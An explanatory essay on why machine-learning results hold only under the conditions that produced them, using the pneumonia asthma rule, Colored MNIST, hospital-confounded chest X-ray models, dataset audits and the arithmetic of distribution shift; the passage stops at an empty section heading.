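# Conditional truth in machine learning: results that hold only under the conditions that produced them

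## What a learned result claims, and under which conditions

Machine learning fits a computer program, called the model, to recorded examples so that it can predict something about new cases, such as whether a patient will survive, what a photograph shows, or whether a borrower will repay. The model captures regularities in records that particular people collected in particular places and years, with the instruments and habits of the time. Such a regularity is often a conditional truth, a claim that holds under stated conditions and may be false without them. Using the claim after those conditions have gone can lead to errors even when there is no mistake in the data or the mathematics, as a pneumonia study from the 1990s illustrates.

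### The asthma rule

The Cost-Effective Health-Care project, centred on the University of Pittsburgh, aimed to lower the cost of treating pneumonia by finding patients who could safely recover at home. In 1987, pneumonia led to over 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States, costing more than 3 billion dollars. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of predicting from a patient's findings whether the patient would die. Doctors could use such predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

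The data were the hospital records of 14,199 adults discharged from 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988. About 11% of them died. The researchers had 46 findings for each patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results, chest X-ray and a history of asthma. They built the models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

One of the eight methods produced readable if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, this method learned that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. The rule does not appear in the 1997 paper, so the story depends on the 2015 account, though Caruana had been on the original team. The pattern itself is better supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when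 they fitted a new model to the same 14,199 patients.

Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients, though asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues attribute the lower death rate to how well that treatment worked. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with a history of asthma tend to seek care sooner. Patients who come in early in the illness might do fairly well at home too, but patients benefit from intensive care only if they receive it. The 2015 paper gives neither the share of asthma patients in intensive care nor death rates by ward, which would help separate the two reasons, so the explanation rests on clinical knowledge. It is still plausible, and invented figures are enough to show what follows from it.

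| Invented death rates | Treated as the hospitals treated them | Treated at home |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 6% | 20% |
| Patients without asthma | 11% | 13% |

A database of hospital patients can supply figures only for the middle column. Asthma patients are safer in that column, so a method that learns this has made no error. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs the right-hand column, where asthma patients are less safe. The rule is true of patients treated under the hospitals' policy but, on these figures, dangerous as advice about who can go without that treatment.

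The researchers knew that their data covered only patients treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues stated that any use of the models depended on the assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying under hospital treatment would also have a very low chance of dying if treated at home. Because the data included only inpatients, an earlier paper from the project, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), labelled the program's two predictions "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "outpatient therapy" and "admit", the options the program was meant to choose between. A trial that randomly assigned pneumonia patients to home or hospital would have supplied the missing data on home treatment, but Cooper and colleagues rejected it as unethical.

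The team kept its most accurate model, a neural network, out of clinical use. If the readable rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the network surely had too, and nobody could inspect it for other patterns like it. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each finding a weight, had learned the same thing about asthma, but a person could see that weight and change it. The caution looks justified in retrospect, because the 2015 model, which was also readable, lowered the estimated risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that both groups had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds heart disease to the list. The rule learner of the 1990s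 had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the team had not noticed those patterns.

### If A, then C

Compare two sentences. "Of the 14,199 patients in the database, 1,542 died." "Pneumonia patients with asthma die less often than other pneumonia patients." The sentence about the 1,542 deaths is a plain fact. It names its own cases, the books on them closed long ago, and nothing that happens later can make it false. The sentence about asthma contains no place, date or treatment, and so it reads as a claim about pneumonia patients everywhere. To get something that the data support, one has to put back what the sentence leaves out:

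If conditions A hold, then claim C.

Here C is the claim that asthma patients die less often, and A covers adults whom hospitals like those 78 admitted in the late 1980s and gave the treatment that such patients usually received there at the time. "If A, then C" stays true even if no hospital works that way any more, but it does not justify asserting C without A.

C can still be true where A fails. The 2015 model also predicted a higher risk of death for patients with cancer, and Caruana and colleagues list drugs that suppress the immune system and the general decline of late-stage disease among the likely reasons. Both also affect patients at home, so the result may well hold outside the hospital, but the hospital data cannot show whether it does. A result's domain of validity is the set of conditions under which it holds. Data from the source, the setting where they were collected, show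 that the result holds at one place in that domain. Judging whether the domain also includes the target, the setting where somebody wants to use the result, usually requires knowing something about why the result holds.

A contains much the same kinds of conditions from one study to the next, and the pneumonia data have an example of each. One is the population, in this case adults without HIV who came from home or a nursing home and had not been in hospital during the week before. A less obvious restriction is that a doctor had already decided to admit them. The database excludes people with mild pneumonia whom a doctor sent home, so even its low-risk patients had looked ill enough to admit.

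A learned result can depend on the period its data came from. The 2015 pneumonia model by Caruana and colleagues has a small jump in risk at age 67, which they tentatively attribute to retirement at around 65 and its effects on activity and health insurance. If they are right, the jump reflects American working life at the time rather than the biology of ageing lungs.

What the model learns depends on how the data were recorded. The database records both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of the patients have a heart rate of zero. The 2015 model assigned a lower risk to patients with no reading for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, apparently because doctors do not order the test for people who look well. In a hospital that tests everyone, a zero would no longer reflect a doctor's impression that the patient looked well. The database also records the most abnormal findings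 from the first 48 hours in hospital, but a doctor deciding in the emergency department does not have 48 hours of findings.

The result also depends on the definition of the outcome. "Died" means died in hospital within 60 days, so a patient who was discharged or transferred counts as alive, even if they died later. The outcome does not include slow recovery or lasting damage.

Last comes the policy in force, that is, what people did about the very features from which the model predicts. The asthma rule depends on this item almost entirely. It is also the one most likely to be missing from the data, because a table of patients' findings need not have any column for what the doctors usually did next. (A hospital that acted on the model would change the policy yet again.)

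### Distributions, errors and test scores

Statistics has a compact notation for all this. Let X stand for what the model receives about a case, here the 46 findings, and Y for the outcome, death or survival. The distribution P(X, Y) gives the probabilities with which inputs and outcomes occur together in a given setting: how common 80-year-olds with asthma are among the patients, for instance, and how often they die. It splits into two factors,

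P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X),

where P(X) is the mix of patients and P(Y | X) is the chance of each outcome for a patient with findings X. The asthma rule is a statement about P(Y | X). Every item in A can affect one factor or the other, usually without appearing anywhere in the notation.

A model f takes the findings x and returns a prediction f(x). A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad the prediction is once the outcome y is known, for example 0 if right and 1 if wrong. The average loss over n recorded cases is the empirical error:

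R_emp(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n.

The expected error, or risk, is the average loss over all cases of a distribution P:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes training as making the empirical error small in the hope that the expected error will be small too. Expected error is defined with respect to a distribution, so a model has a separate expected error for each distribution, and the values can be far apart.

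The hope is reasonable under the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption that all cases, past and future, come independently from one unchanging distribution. Even then, the error on the training data is too low an estimate of R_P(f), because f was fitted to those same cases. The test data are therefore kept out of the fitting. If the assumption holds, their average loss is an unbiased estimate of R_P(f), and its typical deviation from the true value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

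Ambrosino and colleagues trained a series of rule sets, with an increasingly heavy penalty for calling a patient low-risk who then died. At a penalty ratio of 30 to 1, the rule set marked 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of those died, or 0.99%. This met the standard of the project's clinicians, who had thought a rate of about 1% appropriate. The rule set's plain accuracy was only 44.6%, because it put most of the survivors in the high-risk group, so a score also depends on the choice of loss. The standard error of the 0.99% is √(0.0099 · 0.9901 / 1,521), about a quarter of a percentage point, so the true rate plausibly lies between 0.5% and 1.5%.

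The true rate here is the rate of death in hospital among patients from the same hospitals and the same eighteen months, under the same care. All 1,521 patients had hospital treatment. Because the researchers split one database at random, the training set and the test set share every item in A, so a rule that fails only outside A does not lower the test score. The asthma rule could even be expected to improve the score, since asthma patients in the test set also tended to survive. The score is therefore also a conditional truth, that the error will be about this large if future cases come from the same P. More test patients would narrow the interval around this figure, but the figure would still depend on that condition.

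Repeating the split shows how much the results depend on chance, but it does not reveal the fault either, because every split comes from the same database. Cooper and colleagues drew ten further pairs of training and test sets for the neural network, got slightly worse results, and concluded that their original test patients had by chance been somewhat easy to predict. External validation, which means testing the finished model on data from a setting not used to build it, goes further because it brings in a different P. It can still miss the fault. If the new hospital also sends asthma patients straight to intensive care, the rule will pass there too.

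Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point out in *Beyond generalization* that a statistical test of the i.i.d. assumption is possible in principle but needs enormous amounts of data when there are many features, and that in practice people justify the assumption mainly from their knowledge of the field. In the pneumonia project, the relevant knowledge was where hospitals put asthma patients, and nobody thought of it until a doctor saw a readable rule.

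Any difference between the source distribution and the target distribution is a distribution shift. The literature distinguishes three kinds:

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same.
- Label shift: the frequency of outcomes P(Y) changes while P(X | Y), the inputs typical of each outcome, stays the same.
- Concept shift: the relation P(Y | X) itself changes.

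Definitions of concept shift vary. Dive into Deep Learning reserves the term for changes in what the labels mean, as when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis. The University of Pennsylvania course notes *distribution shift* use it more broadly, for changes in the mechanism that connects the features to the label. Sending the asthma patients home is a concept shift in this broader sense because it changes how often such patients die. The same people still arrive with the same findings, so P(X) is unchanged and the shift can't be detected from their records.

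Whether this counts as a shift depends partly on what one includes in X. Suppose the model also receives the place of treatment, T. Then "asthma, intensive care" and "asthma, at home" become different inputs, and P(Y | X, T) may stay the same while the policy changes. This moves one condition out of A, where nobody could see it, and into the model. Cooper and colleagues planned to do this with data from a related study that followed both inpatients and outpatients. It would have been a real improvement, but it wouldn't have fully solved the problem, because doctors choose whom to send home, presumably the patients who look better to them, and the 46 findings don't include everything doctors see.

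### Stable in what respect, and against what?

"If A, then C" is only as good as the description of A, and "similar patients in similar hospitals" is not much of a description. Freiesleben and Grote offer a stricter form. They are philosophers of science, and their subject is robustness, a word that machine-learning researchers apply to many things, often without a definition. On their account nothing is robust full stop. A claim of robustness has four parts: a target, which is the thing that must stay stable; a modifier, which is the thing that changes; a domain, which is the range of changes under consideration; and a tolerance, which is how far the target may move. With T now standing for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance, T is robust to M if

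d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d measures the distance between two values of the target. The expression do(M = m) comes from the mathematics of causation and means that somebody sets M to the value m, rather than observing that it has that value. The intervention need not take place, as long as the target would stay within the tolerance if it did.

For the rule set with 15 deaths among 1,521 low-risk patients, the target is the death rate in that group, 0.99% under hospital care. The modifier is the place of treatment, and its domain is hospital and home. If the tolerance is, say, half a percentage point, the claim is that no more than about 1.5% of these same patients would die if doctors treated them at home. Strictly, a large fall in deaths would also break the inequality, unless one picks a d that ignores improvements. This is essentially the assumption that Cooper and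 colleagues stated in words, with a number in place of their "very low". The do operator is needed because patients whom doctors happened to send home were probably already less ill, so their death rate would be the wrong comparison.

Changing the modifier gives a different claim about the same model. The death rate might be stable across the 78 hospitals but not between hospital and home, so asking whether the rule set is robust makes little sense without saying to what. The domain must also have limits. Every model performs worse on some distribution, so Freiesleben and Grote see little use in a domain that covers everything. The tolerance depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote allow much less variation for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

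A robustness claim must hold for every value in the domain, so a single bad case defeats it, however rare. An estimate of uncertainty instead weights each scenario by its probability, so it can be reassuring when a disaster is possible but unlikely. The strictness of robustness helps protect the asthma patients, but only if the target names them as a group or the domain includes a clinic where most patients have asthma. Otherwise, if they are a small part of the low-risk group, a steep rise in their deaths might hardly change the average for the whole group, and the claim would pass even though they were in serious danger.

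The definition covers changes in the target but not its starting value. A model that gives every patient the same 11% risk cannot rank patients in this hospital or any other, so its ranking ability is perfectly stable but useless. Freiesleben and Grote partly acknowledge this gap by saying that good performance under i.i.d. conditions is necessary for robustness, though not sufficient. The inequality does not include that requirement, so anyone who uses it to state a result's conditions should give the target's starting value along with the other four parts.

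The inequality also does not supply the numbers that go into it. For the pneumonia patients, the value under do(home) was missing in 1997, and further work on the same 14,199 records could not have produced it. The four parts include a place for that number, so a reader can see that it is missing.

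## How models learn correlations that hold only where the data were collected

The pneumonia models learned the asthma pattern for the same reason they learned every other pattern, which is that it lowered their error on the training records. Researchers call a correlation between a feature and the outcome spurious if it holds in the source but need not hold in the target. A model that relies on such a correlation instead of the evidence its makers intended it to use has taken a shortcut, and the general phenomenon is called shortcut learning. Ordinary training produces shortcuts even when everything is working as intended.

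### What training rewards

Logistic regression shows the mechanism in its simplest form. Given features x₁ to x_k with weights w₁ to w_k, it predicts that the outcome is 1 with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁x₁ + … + w_k x_k.

Training begins with arbitrary weights, often zeros, and changes them in small steps, always in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. With this loss, each step adds to the weight w_j the amount

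η · (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) · xᵢⱼ, summed over i = 1, …, n,

where η is a small constant, yᵢ is the outcome of case i (0 or 1), and xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in that case. The difference yᵢ − pᵢ is the model's present error on case i. A weight therefore rises while its feature tends to be high in cases where the prediction is too low, and training comes to rest once no feature has any such relation to the errors that remain.

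The formula uses only outcomes, predictions and feature values, so it doesn't account for why a feature accompanies an outcome. It adjusts a feature's weight in the same way whether the feature is a cause of the disease, a consequence of it or a result of the X-ray department's habits. A deep neural network builds its own features from pixels or words, without anyone listing them in advance, but a similar step adjusts them in response to the same errors.

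In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine training a program to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training photographs stand in green pasture and most of the camels in deserts, so the program can label nearly all of them correctly by calling green pictures cows and beige pictures camels. A program that relies on this rule fails on a cow at the beach.

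The same paper has a small numerical example in which the unstable feature takes almost all the weight. A cause X₁ has variance σ². The outcome Y equals X₁ plus random noise, also with variance σ², and a consequence X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both is

Ŷ = (X₁ + σ² · X₂) / (σ² + 1).

With σ² = 10, the consequence, X₂, gets a weight of 10/11 and the cause, X₁, gets 1/11. These weights are right for the source, where they give a mean squared error of about 0.9, compared with 10 for a prediction from X₁ alone. If someone then intervenes and sets X₂ to one million, Y does not change, but the prediction jumps to about 909,000. A prediction from X₁ alone would be no less accurate than before.

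### Red and green digits

MNIST is a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues used it to build Colored MNIST, an experiment in which they controlled how well each feature predicts the label. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%, so a digit's shape agrees with its final label 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green according to its final label, but deliberately mismatched some of the colours, in a proportion that differed between sets of images.

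| Agreement with the label | Training set 1 | Training set 2 | Both training sets | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

The 85% is a plain average because the two training sets are the same size. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the design, reports 30,000 images in each.

In a logistic regression on the two features, each feature can be coded as +1 if it points to label 1 and −1 if it points to label 0. If the labels are equally common and both weights start at zero, every predicted probability is initially 0.5, and the first step adds 0.35η to the weight of colour and 0.25η to the weight of shape. Training ends with weights near ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for colour and ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 for shape. Because colour has the larger weight, it determines the sign of the weighted sum, and therefore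 the predicted label, whenever the two features point to different labels.

Among 100 typical training images, colour and shape are both right in about 64 and both wrong in about 4. Only colour is right in about 21, and only shape in about 11. Colour is therefore right in nearly two out of three disagreements, so no rule that uses both features can beat always following colour, which scores 85%, ten points more than following shape. In a model that follows colour, shape affects only how confident the model is. In the test set, only shape is right in about two thirds of the images, only colour is right in 2 or 3 out of 100, and the same model scores 10%.

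Arjovsky and colleagues trained a neural network on the pooled images ten times. On average, it got 87.4% right in training and 17.1% in the test, where random guessing would get 50%. A network given the images without colour scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test. A rule based only on colour would score 85% and 10%. The first network probably beat that rule in training because it memorised some images whose colour suggested the wrong label, and in the test presumably because shape sometimes outweighed colour.

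If the researchers had instead held back a random part of the training images as their test, the colour rule would have scored 85% there too. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. This difference is the only warning in the training data that the rule may fail elsewhere, and shuffling the two sets together hides it. Some training methods keep the sets apart to look for relations that stay the same across them. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling is routine, and that the makers of MNIST itself mixed images from different writers so that the training and test images would be alike.

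The experiment artificially ensures that colour predicts the label better than shape in the training data, because flipping a quarter of the labels limits shape to 75% accuracy. It demonstrates that models learn to rely on an unstable feature when it predicts better than a stable one, but real data are needed to find out whether this happens in practice.

### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's network of clinics and hospitals. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers divided the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into training, tuning and test groups, and kept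 all the Indiana images for external validation. They then trained the same kind of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC on both together | AUROC in Indiana |
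|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within NIH and within Mount Sinai, the jointly trained model ranks patients about as well as a model trained on that hospital alone, so the 0.931 is not simply a benefit of having more data. The model has gained the ability to rank an image from one hospital against an image from the other. Zech and colleagues tested how far this could go by ranking the images by hospital alone, and got an AUROC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others come from NIH. If ties count as half, the AUROC of such a ranking is the average of these two shares, roughly 0.86.

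A model can use the link between hospital and disease only if it can tell from an image where it was taken. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to name the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Technicians place a metal token beside the patient to mark left and right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but the network could also recognize an NIH image from most of its regions alone. Within Mount Sinai, a network also separated the portable X-rays of the inpatient wards from those of the emergency department without a mistake. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with black and white reversed, and pneumonia was more common in the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

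This shows that the networks could have used the clue. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC on both together | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
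| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the diagnosis was equally common at each hospital, knowing the hospital did not help predict it, and the model did equally well on internal and external data. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the internal score rose, but none of the gain carried over to Indiana. This is strong evidence because the researchers varied the suspected cause while holding the overall rate of the diagnosis fixed.

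It is less certain whether the shortcut made the models worse in Indiana or merely no better. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.552 to 0.730 for the most imbalanced set in the first row and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one. On the natural data, the jointly trained model had the highest AUROC in Indiana, but its AUROC of 0.931 on data from its training hospitals did not predict its performance elsewhere. Zech and colleagues also could not say which differences "hospital" stood for. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling program counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

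Newer models still have this problem. According to analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* (2026), researchers in Berlin and their partners found that the hospital a tissue sample comes from can often influence current pathology models. Such clues can be hard to remove. Dartmouth Health describes a study of knee X-rays in which models used differences in equipment and markers of the clinical site. When the researchers tried to eliminate these, the models picked up other hidden patterns.

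### Searching the data before training

Zech and colleagues noticed the reversed black and white only when they looked through the images themselves. The preprint *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic search, called G-AUDIT, that takes place before anyone trains the diagnostic model. G-AUDIT tests two things about each attribute A recorded for the cases, such as the patient's age or the year of the image.

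Utility is how much A reveals about the outcome Y. Drenkow and colleagues measure it by mutual information,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. They adjust the result for the number of categories and for agreement by chance. Detectability is how well a model can recover A from the input X, because a diagnostic model usually receives the image and not the attribute. To measure it, they train a separate network to predict A from X, run it on images that it has not trained on, and compute the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. There is a complication where the disease shapes the image. If older patients have more cancer, a network could guess age from the signs of cancer, and age would appear detectable for the wrong reason. In such cases they train a separate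 network within each diagnosis.

An attribute is a likely shortcut when both numbers are high. Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, where the task was to separate malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
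| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three are facts about the photograph, and an audit restricted to the usual patient attributes would have missed them. Height and width are the image's original dimensions. The researchers had resized every image to the same format before the audit, but a network could still recover these dimensions, probably because they go with a particular camera or clinic that leaves other traces in the picture. Skin colour is fairly detectable but has no measured utility, so a model would gain little from using it as a shortcut. A model trained on these images may still work better on some skin colours than on others.

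A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret by itself, so Drenkow and colleagues inserted an artificial mark into the images, set its utility to a chosen level, and trained a diagnostic model. They then tested the model on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the artificial mark is perfectly detectable and a real camera associated with malignant lesions in training is unlikely to be used only for benign ones in testing.

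The audit also works on tables. In a set of 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a temperature shown as a negative number because nobody had entered it. The same audit would easily have found the zeros in the pneumonia database.

On Colored MNIST, the audit would flag both colour and shape and rank colour higher. Without the adjustments, the utility of colour in the pooled training images is about 0.39 bits and that of shape about 0.19, and a network can easily detect both. The ranking describes the data correctly, but it cannot establish that shape is the legitimate feature. Drenkow and colleagues accept that an attribute causally relevant to the task also scores high, and that people who know the field have to decide which attributes are legitimate. The audit is also limited to attributes that somebody recorded. With the hospital's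 name as an attribute, it would surely have flagged the pooled X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. To flag the reversed images from one department, it would have needed a column for the department or the machine.

### Equal scores, different features

In Colored MNIST the training data favour colour over shape, but training data can also favour neither. In an invented variant, colour and shape each agree with the label 85% of the time. A model that follows shape and a model that follows colour then have the same expected error in the source, and a larger test set from the source would not distinguish them. If the colours reverse as before, the shape model's accuracy stays at 85% and the colour model's falls to 10%.

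D'Amour and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that predict about equally well but differ in their inner structure or in their behaviour once in use. Which model results then depends on factors other than prediction error, such as the random starting weights, the design of the network or the selection of inputs. The developers may not realise that the same procedure could have produced a different model.

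Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, gives an example from air-quality monitoring. She trained two linear models to infer the temperature from other readings at a monitoring station. Both models used absolute and relative humidity. One also used readings from the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides sensors, while the other used readings from different sensors. She chose the inputs so that both models would predict well. She trained the models on data from an early period and tested them on data from a later one, after a gap, by which time the sensors' behaviour had changed.

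The models performed about equally well by the usual standards. They had comparable mean squared errors in both periods and similar calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies), and they got worse at similar rates when Žliobaitė added random noise to the inputs. But when she compared their outputs for the same moments in the later period, the difference between them changed in size and direction with the true temperature. This looked like the difference between two thermometers with different scales rather than random noise, which would have averaged out.

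Similar errors limit how much two models can disagree. If their root-mean-square errors on the same data are a and b, their predictions can differ by at most a + b in root mean square, so two models that are each off by 2 degrees can be up to 4 degrees apart. The limit applies only to that data. Žliobaitė describes the shape of the disagreement but doesn't give its size in degrees, and because the inputs were picked for the demonstration, the experiment shows that the effect can occur but not how large or common it is. She grants that such models may still be good enough for prediction or ranking, but she objects to treating their output as a measurement, since the reading would then depend on which model someone happened to install.

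Her practical advice is to train several acceptable models and check whether they agree. This takes little effort, needs no labels from the new setting, and can reveal when the training data leave open which features a model uses. But it misses any shortcut that all the models share. The ten networks trained on Colored MNIST had test scores that averaged 17.1%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. They probably agreed on most images, because they had all learned from the training data to rely on colour.

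### When a source-specific relation is worth using

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. This definition concerns a relation in two settings and depends on someone's expectations, so a feature such as the colour red is not spurious in itself. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions of Colored MNIST with the roles reversed, so that colour has the stable relation to the label and the digit does not. The images still show red and green digits, but a model that relies on the digit is now using the shortcut.

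A further objection is that the word is too harsh for relations that are useful where they hold. For example, someone who knows only that an X-ray comes from Mount Sinai should put the chance of a pneumonia label near 34%, and near 1% if it comes from NIH. A model that ignored the hospital would give worse probabilities at both.

The objection is right, and it turns the matter into a question of how long the conditions will last and what it costs when they end. Colored MNIST gives a figure. Suppose that a share q of future images comes from a setting like the test set and the rest from settings like the training sets. Following colour is right with probability 0.85 · (1 − q) + 0.10 · q, and following shape with probability 0.75. The two are equal at

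0.85 − 0.75q = 0.75, or q = 2/15 ≈ 13%.

Using colour raises accuracy by up to ten points when q is below 13%, but lowers it when q is higher, by 65 points at q = 1. The training images contain no information about q, so developers have to judge it from what they know about where the model will be used, and they can take it into account only if they know that the model relies on colour. For example, developers who believe that an X-ray classifier bases its predictions on the lungs will not think to ask whether the metal tokens are about to change.

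A correlation can also hold at every hospital and still be no use for diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Because hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network could pass external validation at many hospitals. In an emergency department, it might then miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet.

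## How changed conditions make sound predictions wrong

A model that takes no shortcuts and has learned exactly what its training data support can still make wrong predictions when the patients are different, the disease becomes rarer, or the definition of the outcome changes. These changes cause different kinds of errors, so a figure that is reassuring about one change may not help in judging another. Most of the arithmetic behind these errors can be seen in the record of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of American hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

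### Which factor changes

The split of P(X, Y) into P(X) and P(Y | X) has a counterpart that starts from the outcomes:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y).

The joint distribution of patients' findings and disease can be written as a product in two ways. The first multiplies the probability of the findings by the probability of disease given those findings. The second multiplies the probability of disease by the probability of the findings given disease status. If the joint distribution changes, at least one factor in each product must change, and the kinds of shift differ in which factor stays fixed.

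In a covariate shift, P(Y | X) stays fixed. The model gives the same prediction for the same findings, and the outcomes for those findings are as frequent as before, so its average loss r(x) on patients with findings x cannot change either. The expected error is the average of these losses, weighted by how common each set of findings is:

R_P(f) = Σ P(x) · r(x), summed over all x.

Suppose a model errs on 5% of the patients in group A and 30% of those in group B. In the source population, 90% of patients belong to A, so the expected error is 0.9 · 5% + 0.1 · 30% = 7.5%. In the target population, only 40% belong to A, so the expected error is 0.4 · 5% + 0.6 · 30% = 20%. The error nearly triples even though the model's error within each group is unchanged. The 20% can be calculated in advance from the two group errors and the new mix, and importance weighting corrects results by extending the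 same idea to individual cases. The 7.5% alone is not enough to predict the new error, because a model that errs on 7.5% of both groups has the same average in the source population but would still err on 7.5% of patients in the target population.

In a label shift, P(X | Y) stays fixed and the disease becomes more or less frequent. Take a program with a sensitivity of 80% (it raises an alarm for 80% of sick patients) and a specificity of 90% (it raises none for 90% of healthy ones). Each figure concerns patients with one outcome only, so neither depends on how many of them there are. The share of alarms that are right, called the positive predictive value or PPV, does depend on the prevalence π, the share of patients who are sick:

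PPV = sensitivity · π / (sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)).

| Among 1,000 patients | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 14% |
| Errors of both kinds | 120 (12%) | 102 (10.2%) |

The overall error in the bottom row falls slightly because the program is more accurate on healthy patients than on sick ones, and there are now more healthy patients. A hospital that monitored only the error rate would think the program had improved, even though six in seven of its alarms were false.

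Concept shift changes P(Y | X), so the same inputs lead to different outcomes than before. Suppose 70 of 100 patients with identical findings develop a complication. A model that must answer yes or no makes the fewest errors by answering yes for all of them, and it is wrong 30 times. If a new treatment then reduces the number of complications to 40, the model still answers yes because the findings are the same. It is now wrong 60 times, while answering no would be wrong 40 times.

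These categories overlap. A label shift normally changes P(Y | X) too, as in the fall from 67% to 14% for the same alarm. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses only two categories, covariate shift and semantic shift, and defines semantic shift as any change in P(Y | X), whether or not P(X) also changes. Under that definition, a label shift is usually a semantic shift. Keeping label shift separate is still useful because the new prevalence alone determines how P(Y | X) changes, whereas in other concept shifts the change can be different for every set of findings.

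Whether it is reasonable to assume a label shift or a covariate shift depends on what caused the change. A winter outbreak makes influenza more common without altering its symptoms, which is close to a pure label shift. A clinic that starts accepting older patients sees something closer to a covariate shift, provided risk still depends on age and the other findings in the same way. Moving a model from one hospital to another usually changes the patients, how common the disease is, and how staff record data, all at once.

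### Ranking, calibration and the threshold

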